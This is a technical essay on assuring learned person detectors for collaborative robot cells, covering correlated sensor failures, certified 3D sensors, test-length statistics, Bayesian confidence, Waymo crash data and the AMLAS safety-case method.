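The covariance is positive if the entries that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Suppose the pallets also block some of the scanner's beams, so that it misses 10% of the people who come from behind them and nobody else. The scanner then misses 1 entry in 10,000, as before. Both devices miss 5% of 10% of 1 in 1,000 entries, or 5 in a million, as in the previous example. The pallets create this overlap even though the scanner and the detector share no part, program or supplier, and their misses are independent among the people behind the pallets.

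The 5% in this example may be too low, since detectors miss partly hidden people far more often than that in single pictures.

The covariance can also be negative, and the two devices then do better together than they would if they were independent. Steam blocks a camera's view, but a scanner registers it as an object and stops the arm. Someone who leans in above the scanner's plane may be in plain view of a camera. If everyone the scanner missed were in plain view of a camera like this, and the detector missed only 1 in 10,000 of them, both devices would miss 1 entry in 100 million, a tenth as many as independence predicts.

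*Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the Littlewood–Miller model to neural networks. It lists three conditions under which different design choices lead to fewer shared failures: the choices are logically unrelated, they fail because of different factors, and neither method is superior to the other. It also concludes that methods with different difficulties will have negatively correlated failures. The pallets are a counterexample, because the scanner and the detector differ on almost every entry and still fail together. Whether the methods fail for different reasons matters more than how many entries they differ on.

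A scanner can mislead developers about how much they have improved the detector. Whenever the scanner stops the arm and the detector has reported nobody, the recording contains a miss that the developers can add to the training data. This makes difficult images easy to collect, but they show only people whom the scanner already catches. Retraining might remove 900 of the detector's 1,000 misses per million entries and still leave all 5 that the scanner also misses. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the same trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but can make the versions more alike. Finding the joint misses requires a third source, such as people reviewing video, and counting enough of them in testing is difficult.

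### Certified sensors that cover a volume

Some joint misses disappear if the conventional sensor has fewer blind spots. In Wessling (2026), *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified*, Knut Sandven, head of the Norwegian sensor maker Sonair, says planar scanners catch a person's legs but miss anything that does not cross the plane, such as someone leaning towards the robot. Designers compensate with large margins and low speeds. Sandven sells a competing product, but this blind spot follows from the geometry of a planar scan. In an interview in Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, he also describes a worker crouching beside a moving vehicle, with head and torso low in its path and outside the scanner's plane.

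Some certified sensors now cover a volume. A time-of-flight camera sends out light and measures how long the light takes to return from each point in view. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes one by SICK, the safeVisionary2, which can detect an upper body leaning into the hazardous area and guard the sides of a vehicle as it turns. It is rated PL c, but the robot cell needs PL d, so this camera could not be the only device that stops the arm.

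The American company Sensory Robotics reached PL d with its SR-1, which adds time-of-flight sensing to existing robot arms. The system slows the robot and then stops it if a person or object comes too close. According to University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026), the safety organisation UL certified the system, which marked its move from prototype to production. The company's release, in Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), gives a rate of 1.73 dangerous failures per 10 million hours, which would use up about 17% of the limit in the robot cell.

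Sonair's ADAR One is an ultrasonic sensor that covers half a sphere. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* gives its range as 5 metres, which a walking person crosses in about 3 seconds. The sensor is rated SIL 2 and PL d, with fewer than 1.5 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. The headline's "first" is true of ultrasonic sensors, but Sensory Robotics had announced its own certificate almost three weeks earlier.

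Sonair also needed a new way to prove detection for its certification. Wessling reports that the usual standard, IEC 61496, defines detection capability with test pieces for optical devices, whereas ultrasonic detection depends on how strongly an object reflects sound. Sonair used IEC 62998, the technology-neutral sensor standard, to restate the tests for sound. Physical test pieces still work for an ultrasonic sensor, unlike for a learned detector, because echoes follow known physics.

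These products stop a machine for any object, so they remove blind spots but not unnecessary stops for vehicles. The failure rates on their certificates also don't account for where a site mounts them or what stands in front of them. New Equipment Digest goes too far in suggesting that integrators can install the ADAR One without custom safety case documentation for each deployment. The certificate doesn't cover the number of entries at a site or the pallets that block the sensor's view.

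Whether two sensors miss the same person may depend more on their physical principles than on their ratings. Cameras, laser scanners and time-of-flight cameras all depend on light, and Sandven points out that dust, glare and matte or transparent surfaces can disturb optical sensors. Ultrasound avoids those problems, but it and a learned detector could still miss the same person for other reasons. A thick padded coat, for example, might reflect little sound and also hide the outline of the body.

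### A humanoid robot and a soldering robot

Two designs published in 2026 take opposite approaches to relying on an uncertified stop in a safety case. Ding and colleagues set up a humanoid robot in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a conveyor around most of it and a light curtain across the open side. The light curtain can stop the robot, and so can a lidar on the robot when it detects a nearby obstacle. Ding and colleagues count only the light curtain in their safety argument because they haven't established the lidar stop's Performance Level, how many of its faults it detects, or whether it is independent of the rest of the system.

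Because the lidar stop is excluded from the safety claim, nobody has to prove how often it misses people. The lidar may still protect somebody, such as a person already inside when the robot restarts. The safety case must show only that the lidar stop cannot interfere with the curtain's stop or cause danger through false stops. The same approach would suit the learned detector in the robot cell if the scanner alone could meet the limit.

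*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* describes a soldering robot that is slowed and stopped by a neural monitor, with no certified sensor as backup. The monitor uses points from a laser sensor to predict, ten times a second, which 5-centimetre cubes of space contain an obstacle, and doesn't try to recognise people. The developers first tried a conventional rule based on distance, but it caused too many false stops in the cluttered workspace.

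The researchers trained the network in a simulation in which moving boxes of random size stood in for workers. In the real cell, it detected obstacles in empty space, so they added to the training data less than 8 minutes of recordings made there with nobody nearby, all labelled empty. This may have reduced false stops but increased misses, because the training data contained no real people and every real recording trained the network to detect nothing.

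The factory trial was too short to show how often the monitor misses a visit. A worker came to load or unload parts every 12 to 15 minutes, or 20 to 26 times in 5 hours and 10 minutes. A monitor that missed 1 visit in 20 would have about a 30% chance of detecting all 24 visits in a trial of that length. The developers measured delays and collision energy, but not the share of visits the monitor missed.

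They also tried a stop zone made of spheres that surround the robot's joints and grow as the robot speeds up. In replayed recordings, this zone added 11% to production time, slightly more than the fixed zone they used in the factory.

If the monitor fails, the workers are protected mainly because the robot is light and slow and stops when it senses a collision. The developers left the face out of their collision scenarios because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 metres above the floor, below the height of most heads, but a worker who bends down to inspect a part brings their face into that range. The energy limits also cover only blunt contact, and one of the arms holds a hot soldering iron. The robot cell's heavy arm would not have even this protection, so a design without a certified sensor there would depend entirely on the detector.

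### Whether AI should ever carry the safety function

Michael Bearman, the safety officer of the warehouse-robot company Vecna Robotics, argues in EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* that a learned system should never decide whether a robot stops for a worker. He writes that nobody fully understands how such a system will behave in every situation, and that it has no true fail-safe. He says a stop should follow "defined, verifiable logic rather than probabilistic judgment" and work even when the robot's navigation software misreads its surroundings. Sandven similarly advises keeping the certified channel separate from the AI, so that an error in the AI cannot disable it.

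Bearman's comparison with chatbots that invent facts is weak, because a frozen detector gives the same output for the same picture. His point about incomplete understanding is stronger, because it describes the functional insufficiencies of learned detectors, which no monitor tested so far removes.

But a system with defined logic can also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. In Bearman's own example, a robot in a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot did what its designers intended, but they had not considered its cargo. Planar scanners also have simple, verifiable logic, yet they miss a person who leans over the beam. Certified sensors that cover a volume weaken this argument, because they remove many of those blind spots without AI.

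Other replies concern what conventional sensors cannot do at any height. NVIDIA promotes AI agents that use cameras around a building to warn robots of things their own sensors can't reach. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, a guide to assuring robots, proposes learned analysis of ordinary camera pictures because fences and light gates take up space, cost money and prevent people and robots from working closely together. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*, a vendor's article, argues that a robot must know an obstacle is a human. In the older method, workers wear electronic tags, but they lose them or forget to put them on.

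The disagreement depends on whether the learned component can only make a machine more cautious or can also make it less cautious. A wall camera that slows a truck before a blind corner fits Bearman's rule, as long as the truck's own scanner can still stop it. A robot arm that keeps working beside a vehicle when a scanner would have stopped the arm does not fit the rule, because the detector must either cancel the scanner's stop or replace the scanner. Anyone who proposes this for the robot cell has to prove that the limit of 2 in 10 million is met, separately from any legal requirements for learned safety components.

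Applied strictly, Bearman's rule would also rule out a detector that can add stops but never cancel them. Excluding such a detector from the robot cell would be a mistake, because it catches most of the people the scanner misses. If it misses 5% of them, dangerous failures fall from one every 2,000 hours to one every 40,000. The detector could make the cell less safe only indirectly, for example if false stops led workers to bypass the system or if designers shrank the scanner's field.

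### Machines that cannot simply stop

All of these arrangements assume that an unnecessary stop causes no immediate harm. That is true of an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid robot that loses power may fall beside a worker or across an exit. According to EHS Today, such robots weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms).

A walking robot can also fall if it halts abruptly with its power still on. According to Ding and colleagues, a robot with both feet on the ground can stop quickly, but one in mid-step generally has to put its foot down first. The separation distance has to allow for the slower case. Ding and colleagues cut the robot's communication link in four ways, three times each, and it came to a balanced standstill every time within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. A walking person can cover up to 2.1 metres in 1.3 seconds. The twelve successful stops are encouraging, but they are too few to put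 a useful limit on how often the robot would fall.

If stops are dangerous, a second device that can trigger them adds risk as well as removing it. Suppose a walking robot worked in a cell with the same scanner, detector and entries as the robot cell, and 1 stop in 10,000 ended with the robot falling onto somebody. With a 5% overlap, the detector would prevent about one dangerous failure every 2,100 hours. If it also caused five false stops an hour, these would cause one such fall every 2,000 hours, so the detector would do slightly more harm than good.

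Road vehicles have the same problem. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking to guard against false alarms. It had also switched off the factory-fitted system, so the car in the Tempe collision had no independent device that could stop it.

Slowing such machines early is more useful than adding more ways to stop them. A learned detector that recognises a person from several metres away can give a humanoid time to finish its step and stand still before anyone reaches the light curtain. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that industrial teams should define approved exit states for autonomous robots, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to run. Ding and colleagues note that an interruption can leave the workpiece in an undefined position, so a humanoid's exit state also has to include whatever it is carrying.

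Ding and colleagues also describe a learned monitor from other research that predicts whether a humanoid can still come to a balanced stop, and triggers a fallback before that becomes impossible. This may reduce falls, but the monitor's output is a probability learned from data, so a safety case that relied on it would need to show how often it is wrong, as it would for a detector that misses people.

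## What testing can and cannot prove

A learned detector that is the robot cell's only safeguard must miss fewer than 2 in 10 million entries. The most direct evidence that it meets this limit is a long series of entries without a miss, and the required length of the series can be calculated.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses each entry with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that it gets through n entries without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

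(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For the cell, p is 2 × 10⁻⁷, so n is 15 million entries. At 5 entries an hour, one cell would need 3 million hours, or about 342 years.

Engineers call this result 95% confidence. It means that if the true miss rate were above the limit, a run this long without a miss would happen at most 5% of the time. The detector does not necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the limit. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same formula to self-driving cars and notes that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level the cell would need only 3.5 million entries, but a detector exactly at the limit would pass half the time.

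A busier cell does not shorten the test. With 50 entries an hour instead of 5, the entries accumulate ten times as fast, but the limit per entry is ten times stricter, so the test still takes 3 million hours. Testers can save time only by running many cells at once or by paying people to walk in more often than they normally would.

A detector that meets the limit can also fail the test. One that misses 1 entry in 10 million, half the permitted rate, would miss 1.5 entries on average in a test of 15 million, and has a 78% chance of missing at least one. If it misses exactly one, the testers need about 24 million entries in total to make the same claim, and if it misses two, about 32 million. A detector's miss rate has to be about 58 times lower than the limit for it to have a 95% chance of passing without a miss.

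Measuring the miss rate takes longer than showing that it is below a limit. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, testers have to observe about 96 failures to estimate a rate to within 20%. A detector whose miss rate is at the cell's limit would take 480 million entries to produce that many misses.

### The Fraunhofer prototype

Developers cannot test for centuries, so they often measure the miss rate per frame, where data is plentiful, and calculate the rest. Kurzidem and colleagues published the numbers for the prototype they described in April 2026, which makes it a good case to check.

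Their laboratory imitates a production hall, with a robot arm in the middle and people working around it. Three ceiling cameras record the arm in colour and depth from different angles, so that if one camera cannot see a person, another may. A neural network looks for people and automated vehicles in the pictures. Their conventional motion detector runs alongside the network and is more stable because it uses the depth data. The system then decides whether a person is present.

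Kurzidem and colleagues built their test set from scenes in which typical detectors struggle, and recorded more whenever they found a situation that the data did not cover well. They labelled 7,532 people in 2,520 frames. The detector missed 1,897 of them, or 25.2%. They do not report separately how many of the missed people the motion detector would have caught.

Their risk assessment called for PL b, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is ten times the rate allowed for the robot cell. A detector that misses a person in one frame in four is far from meeting that, so they proposed combining frames. If the system fails only when the detector misses a person in nine frames in a row, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million. With eight frames it would be 16 in a million. They conclude that nine frames satisfy the requirement,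 since 4 in a million is below 10⁻⁵. They add that this works only if the samples are statistically independent, which amounts to saying that the detector has no systematic errors.

Even with that condition, the comparison mixes two units. Four in a million is a probability per entry, while the PL b limit is a rate per hour. In the robot cell, with 5 entries an hour, the stop function would fail about 20 times in a million hours, twice the limit. The claim holds for a site with no more than two entries an hour. Adding a tenth frame would bring the robot cell within the limit, at about 5 failures in a million hours, but ten frames take a second and the cell allows only 0.3 seconds for detection.

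Assuming that misses are independent from frame to frame causes a far larger error. Suppose that 1% of the people who enter are hard to see, perhaps because they carry a large box, and the detector misses them in 95% of frames. It misses everyone else in about 24.5% of frames, so the average is still 25.18%. The chance of nine misses in a row is 0.95⁹, or 63%, for the hard-to-see group and negligible for everyone else. The detector therefore misses about 6 entries in 1,000, and the robot cell would have a dangerous failure every 32 hours, while PL b allows one every 100,000 hours.

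An easier test set would not remove the problem. Even if the average miss rate were only 1% of frames, people with boxes could account for 0.95 percentage points of it, so there could still be the same 6 missed entries in 1,000.

A direct test would look for nine consecutive misses of the same person. The 7,532 labels contain at most about 840 separate stretches of nine frames. Even if the detector had found the person at least once in every stretch, the zero-failure rule would support only the claim that it misses at most about 1 entry in 280. Kurzidem and colleagues accept that there are too few test samples for measurement alone to be enough. They want to add tests of properties such as robustness, for example checking that a tiny amount of noise in a clear picture causes no more than 0.01% new errors. Such a test can expose a fragile network, but it doesn't measure how often the detector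 misses an entry.

### Frames, visits and people

The zero-failure rule counts independent trials, so testers have to decide what one trial is. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) shows how this choice affects the error limits that test data can support. It examines object detection with laser sensors under different conditions, such as rain and distance, on two public driving datasets. To show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the researchers needed 2,995 independent trials without an error. When they counted each frame as a trial, both datasets were large enough to support a limit of 1 in 100 in every condition, but neither was large enough to support 1 in 1,000 in any condition. When they counted each driving scene as a trial, one dataset had only 150, fewer than the 299 needed for a limit of 1 in 100. That dataset had too few rain scenes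 to support even a limit of 1 in 10 for rain.

Counting scenes is the safer choice, since frames from one scene show the same people in the same weather. In the robot cell, the corresponding unit is the entry, but entries are not fully independent either. Suppose the 15 million entries come from 1,000 cells with 50 regular workers each, so that 50,000 people walk in 300 times each. If the detector either always finds a given worker or never does, depending on build, gait and clothing, the sample size is 50,000. A test with no misses would then show that the detector misses fewer than 6 workers in 100,000, which is 300 times weaker than the limit per entry.

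Thumm and colleagues report, with 99.999% confidence, a bound on dangerous failures that lies just inside PL d. They use conformal prediction, which measures errors on a set of calibration examples and sets a margin wide enough to contain a chosen share of those errors. To set a margin that fails in at most a share ε of cases, the method needs at least 1/ε − 1 calibration examples, or about 5 million when ε is 2 in 10 million. Thumm and colleagues also assume that one person is in view throughout, and leave people who enter or leave to future work. Their bound therefore covers errors in a person's estimated and predicted position, and a safety case for the robot cell would still need evidence that the detector detects the person at the edge of the zone.

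### Adding what was known before the test

The zero-failure rule uses no prior knowledge of the detector. Developers usually have some, because they chose the data, tested earlier versions and built safeguards around the detector. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results. An assessor assigns probabilities to possible miss rates before the test, then updates them using the results.

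The danger is that the assessor has to describe a whole distribution of probabilities, and with no failures in the data, the details of that distribution largely determine the answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use a more cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor gives only one number, θ, the prior confidence that the miss rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. Many distributions agree with that number, and the method uses the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test. For n entries without a miss, the confidence that the miss rate is below the limit p is then at least:

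θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula describes the worst case, in which all the probability that the assessor assigned to good detectors sits exactly at the goal and all the rest sits just above the limit. A detector far above the limit would soon fail during the test, so one that barely exceeds it is the hardest to rule out.

In the robot cell, let the goal be ten times better than the limit, or 2 misses in 100 million entries. The number of clean entries needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ:

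| Prior confidence that the detector meets the goal | Entries needed without a miss | Years in one cell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 million | 652 |
| 50% | 16 million | 374 |
| 90% | 4.2 million | 95 |
| 94% | 1.1 million | 24 |
| 95% | none | 0 |

An assessor with less than about 56% prior confidence needs more entries than the zero-failure rule requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. To show that a car is as safe as human drivers, an assessor would need 69 million miles without a death if they were 90% confident beforehand that it was a hundred times safer, and 476 million miles if they were 10% confident.

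In the last two rows of the table, raising the assessor's prior confidence from 90% to 94% removes three-quarters of the testing, yet nobody can measure the difference between those two levels of confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence can come from simulation, or from simple safeguards that contain no learned parts and that engineers can verify in the usual way. An assessor might justify 90% for the laser scanner in the robot cell. But a learned detector alone has no full specification to verify against, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would justify 90% confidence in a rate of 2 in 100 million before any testing at that scale.

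Here too, a single miss makes the test much longer. A miss is ten times as likely from a detector at the limit as from one at the goal, so the assessor with 90% prior confidence then needs at least 17 million entries instead of 4.2 million.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. They describe a series of tests by x, the probability that any given test fails, and λ, the probability that a test fails if the one before it failed. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and if λ is larger, failures come in clusters. The assessor states how probable such clustering is, and the method again finds the worst case.

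In the worst case, λ equals 1 and every test gives the same result as the one before. If the first entry is clean, all the others will be too, so a million clean entries provide no more evidence than one. Real tests can come close to this when the same few people walk the same path in the same light.

In the robot cell, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the detector meets the goal might assign 1% to the possibility that the tests cannot fail. As clean entries accumulate, confidence rises to about 98% at around 20 million entries, then declines, and is below 95% again after 78 million. It declines because even a detector that meets the goal occasionally misses an entry. Such a detector becomes less and less likely to produce a very long clean run, while tests that cannot fail would always produce one. If the assessor assigns 5% instead of 1%, confidence peaks at about 93%, and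 no number of clean entries will raise it to 95%.

Salako and Zhao write that when a test shows suspiciously few failures, it may be easier than real use, or the procedure that checks the results may overlook failures. In a test of person detection, the check is usually a human labeller or another sensor, and either can miss the same half-hidden person as the detector. Salako and Zhao also found that in some cases a few isolated failures support more confidence than none, because the failures are evidence that the test can reveal them. Testers can check this by including entries into the cell that they know the detector handles poorly, and confirming that the logs record the misses.

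### RAND's miles and Waymo's

The fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. They concluded that nobody could drive such distances before putting the cars on the market.

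In a mailing-list discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's related estimate that it would take 400 years to measure the rate precisely "just silly", because a company could use 100,000 cars instead of 100. Lorenzo Strigini, who worked on the conservative Bayesian method, defended RAND's conclusion for anyone whose only evidence is distance driven without accidents. He agreed that its assumption that the car and its surroundings never change is normally wrong, and added that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

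Jones was right about scale. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in RAND's calculation. But Waymo drove most of those miles in a commercial service, after release, and RAND's test was supposed to come before release.

The distance also doesn't prove what RAND's test would have proved, because Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. According to Waymo, its rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse was 95% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% less frequent, at 0.67 per million miles against 3.77. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a much shorter distance can show a difference, and a reduction this large is very unlikely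 to be chance. An independent study also found that Waymo crashed less often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

For the detection of people, the most relevant number is pedestrian crashes with injuries. Waymo had 7, where human drivers would have had 93. With 95% confidence, its true rate is below one in 20 million miles. This is strong evidence about the car as a whole, but little evidence about the component that recognises pedestrians. If a car's cameras missed 1 pedestrian in 100 and its laser sensors independently missed 1 in 100,000, the crash record would be the same as if the two figures were swapped. A miss also doesn't appear in the crash record if the pedestrian steps back or the car is slowing down anyway. Converting crashes per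 mile into misses per encounter would also require knowing how many pedestrians crossed in front of the cars.

The record also doesn't cover all driving conditions. Analysts object that the data comes only from urban roads that Waymo had mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near San Francisco, and California then barred its driverless cars from freeways. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrections. Sataua reports that, according to Waymo, the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, so they would not appear in the injury figures. Developers learn about a weakness like this from near misses in a particular condition long before it changes an average.

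The same article quotes Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher, who points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that covered most of the distance. Waymo uses its safety case, not the mileage, to decide before each software release whether it is safe enough. It then uses the crash record to check that this process works. A robot manufacturer could use the record of its installed cells in the same way.

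### Tests that resemble the site

All these calculations assume that each kind of entry makes up the same share of the test as it does of real use. Salako and Zhao call the mix in real use the operational profile. Fifteen million test entries by upright volunteers in a bright laboratory would show only how well the detector works under those conditions.

Waiting for rare conditions to occur naturally is slow, so testers can split the problem. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 includes a method for this, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) examines:

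rate of hazardous behaviour = rate of the triggering condition × probability of hazardous behaviour when it occurs

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people enter the robot cell crouching. If the detector never missed anyone else, it could miss 1 in 5,000 of the crouching people and still meet the limit. Under the zero-failure rule, testing for that miss rate takes 15,000 crouching entries without a miss. A few volunteers could stage that many in several weeks, but in normal operation they would take 342 years to occur.

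The share of people who crouch is also an estimate. If an engineer watches 10,000 entries, about 12 weeks of operation, and counts 10 crouching people, the true share could plausibly be as high as 1.8 in 1,000. To claim 95% confidence in the combined result, the testers can require 97.5% for each factor. The number of staged entries needed then rises from 15,000 to about 34,000.

Splitting the problem helps with rare conditions but not with common ones. The other 999 people in 1,000 walk in normally, and showing that the detector misses fewer than 2 in 10 million of them still takes 15 million entries. If the limit is split equally between the two groups, each needs twice as many trials. Staged tests also cover only the conditions on the list, and volunteers who know they are in a test may crouch more neatly than a mechanic looking for a dropped screw.

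Simulation can supply millions of entries in days. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020 and driven about 20 million. The paper treats simulation as a source of prior confidence, but only as far as people can trust the simulator. For the robot cell, that trust would vary with the question. A simulation can reliably show which paths into the cell a stack of pallets hides from the cameras, because that depends on geometry. It is much weaker evidence that the detector will recognise a real protective suit, because the simulated suit looks the way a programmer thought it would. Any miss in simulation is worth investigating, but a clean run is convincing only if the simulator's earlier misses have matched those on the floor.

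### Retraining and the test count

When the detector misses somebody during a trial, the natural response is to add the pictures to the training data and retrain it. Retraining produces a different detector, and the earlier entries without a miss were tests of the old one. Zhao and colleagues noted in 2019 that a redesign after a failure can make earlier data obsolete. With 1,000 cells, 15 million entries take about 125 days, so a manufacturer that retrained every three months would never finish a count.

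Some of the old evidence can carry over when a detector is thoroughly retrained or moved to a new environment. Zhao and colleagues (2020) treat either change as a move from one unknown failure rate to another. An assessor can transfer confidence between the two only by justifying a link, for example that the new version is very probably no worse than the old one. That is not a safe assumption for person detectors, since Khoshkdahan and colleagues' extra training reduced some kinds of misses but raised the overall miss rate at the same threshold. The link is easier to justify where a simple safety subsystem without learned parts provides most of the protection, because retraining then changes the total risk less.

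Recorded tests are easier to reuse for a robot cell than for a car. A new version of a car's software may brake earlier, and the rest of a recorded drive then no longer matches what the car would see. In the cell, only the three pictures after someone crosses the edge matter, and the detector has no influence on them. Engineers can store those pictures for every entry and run each new version of the detector on all of them. For 15 million entries, that is 45 million pictures per camera, which a computer handling 100 a second would finish in about five days.

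This recovers most of the count, but only if the recordings stay out of training, because missed entries that the developers train on can no longer serve as test evidence. Choosing between versions also weakens the evidence. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of a clean result, but if the developers try ten such versions on the same recordings, and the versions' misses are independent, the chance that at least one comes out clean is 40%. Developers usually guard against this by keeping a set of recordings that nobody opens until the final version is ready, and replacing it after use. New cameras or a new mounting height make the old recordings unrepresentative, so the count starts again.

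### Trial running beside a certified sensor

This testing requires a way to collect millions of real entries without endangering anyone. The detector can run in working cells and log its reports without controlling the arm, while a certified scanner triggers the stops. Car developers do something similar when a trained driver takes over in an emergency and engineers later work out what the car would have done without the intervention.

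Each time the scanner stops the arm, the log records whether the detector had reported a person within the 0.3 seconds it is allowed. The two devices' clocks have to agree closely, since an error of a tenth of a second is one whole frame. If the detector reported nobody, someone reviews the video to see whether the object was a person or a vehicle. With four vehicle passes an hour, a trial of 3 million cell hours would produce 12 million such clips, and reviewing them at five seconds each would take almost 17,000 hours. Reviewers could use the vehicles' position records to exclude most of these clips, but this would also exclude clips of a person walking beside a vehicle.

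The trial measures how often the detector misses people whom the scanner catches. It cannot count the people whom both devices miss, because neither records them. If either device can stop the arm, these joint misses are the ones that matter, and the detector may miss at most 1 in 500 of the people whom the scanner misses. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 1,500 entries that the scanner missed and the detector caught. The scanner misses 1 entry in 10,000, so 1,500 such entries occur in 15 million, the same number as before. Adding the scanner makes the trial safe to run but no shorter. Testers can instead switch off the arm and stage 1,500 entries that avoid the scanner's beams, which takes a few days. The staged entries have to resemble the ways people really get past the beams, and the best way to find these is to have someone review video from a second camera elsewhere in the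 hall.

Spreading the trial over many sites makes it faster, but the result is an average over those sites. Suppose the detector misses nobody in 999 of 1,000 cells, but misses 1 entry in 10,000 in the last cell because of a badly placed rack. The average miss rate would be 1 in 10 million, well within the limit. Over 125 days, each cell would have 15,000 entries, so the cell with the rack would produce 1.5 misses on average, with a 22% chance of none. In that cell, a detector working alone would let the arm move into somebody's path about once every 2,000 hours.

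A single cell's 15,000 clean entries support a claim of only about 1 miss in 5,000, so the manufacturer cannot find such a cell from its record alone. It has to compare each site's camera angles, lighting, obstructions and clothing with the trial conditions, and stage entries where the view is worst before giving the detector any authority there. Workers may also change their habits once the detector has that authority. If the site removes a scanner that used to stop the arm for every passing trolley, workers may start taking short cuts through the zone, and the trial entries would no longer match those the detector has to handle.

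## A complete published safety case, from requirement to argument

A long run of clean entries is only one piece of evidence in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York (2021), sets out a method for building the whole argument for a learned component. A Swedish team followed it for SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and published the requirements, data, test results and argument in full, so anyone can check the whole case. The tables show a weakness that the conclusions don't mention.

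### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is for networks, like the detector in the robot cell, that developers train on labelled examples before putting them to use. It covers only the learned component, so developers need other methods for the rest of the machine.

The developers work through six stages while they build the component, and return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem. At the end of each stage they fill in a template, a piece of argument in goal structuring notation with blanks for the project's own claims and evidence. The six completed templates and the documents they refer to make up the component's safety case.

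| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | the machine's safety requirements; descriptions of the site, the machine and the component | the safety requirements that the component has to meet |
| 2. Requirements | the component's safety requirements | measurable requirements on the network, and the results of checking them |
| 3. Data | the requirements on the network | requirements on the data, three separate data sets, a log of how the team made them, and the results of checking them |
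| 4. Model learning | the requirements on the network, development data, internal test data | the trained network, a log of design decisions, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | the trained network, its requirements, verification data | verification results and a log of how the team obtained them |
| 6. Deployment | the trained network, the machine's safety requirements, descriptions of the site and machine, test scenarios | results of tests on the whole machine, and a log of the errors to expect |

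The requirement from the scoping stage doesn't mention neural networks. For the robot cell, the detector would have to report a person within 0.3 seconds of their crossing the edge, failing in fewer than 2 of 10 million entries. Hawkins and colleagues note that a non-learned backup can reduce what is required of the component, as the laser scanner does in the robot cell if either device can stop the arm. AMLAS assumes this requirement is correct, and the safety case for the whole machine has to justify that assumption.

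In the requirements stage, developers translate this into properties they can measure on the network. They always need requirements on performance, such as a miss rate, and on robustness, such as finding people in any pose. Domain experts can review these requirements, or the developers can simulate a machine whose detector only just meets them and check whether it is safe. In the robot cell, such a simulation would soon show the problem with a per-frame limit on misses that lets the detector miss the same person in every frame.

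The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For example, pictures taken at head height would not be relevant if the cell's cameras hang from the ceiling. Developers train on the development data and choose between candidate networks using the internal test data. Other people collect the verification data, look for realistic ways to make the network fail, and do not show the pictures to the developers.

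Verification has to cover every requirement at least once, by testing or mathematical proof. Proofs for neural networks usually show that small changes to the pixels of one picture do not change the answer. Hawkins and colleagues point out that such proofs give little evidence of how well the network works in rain.

The deployment stage covers the move to the real machine. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) revised this stage so that developers list and check their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, and keep monitoring them in use. In their example, a car's computer stores the network's numbers less precisely than the training software did, so the developers have to repeat the verification on that computer.

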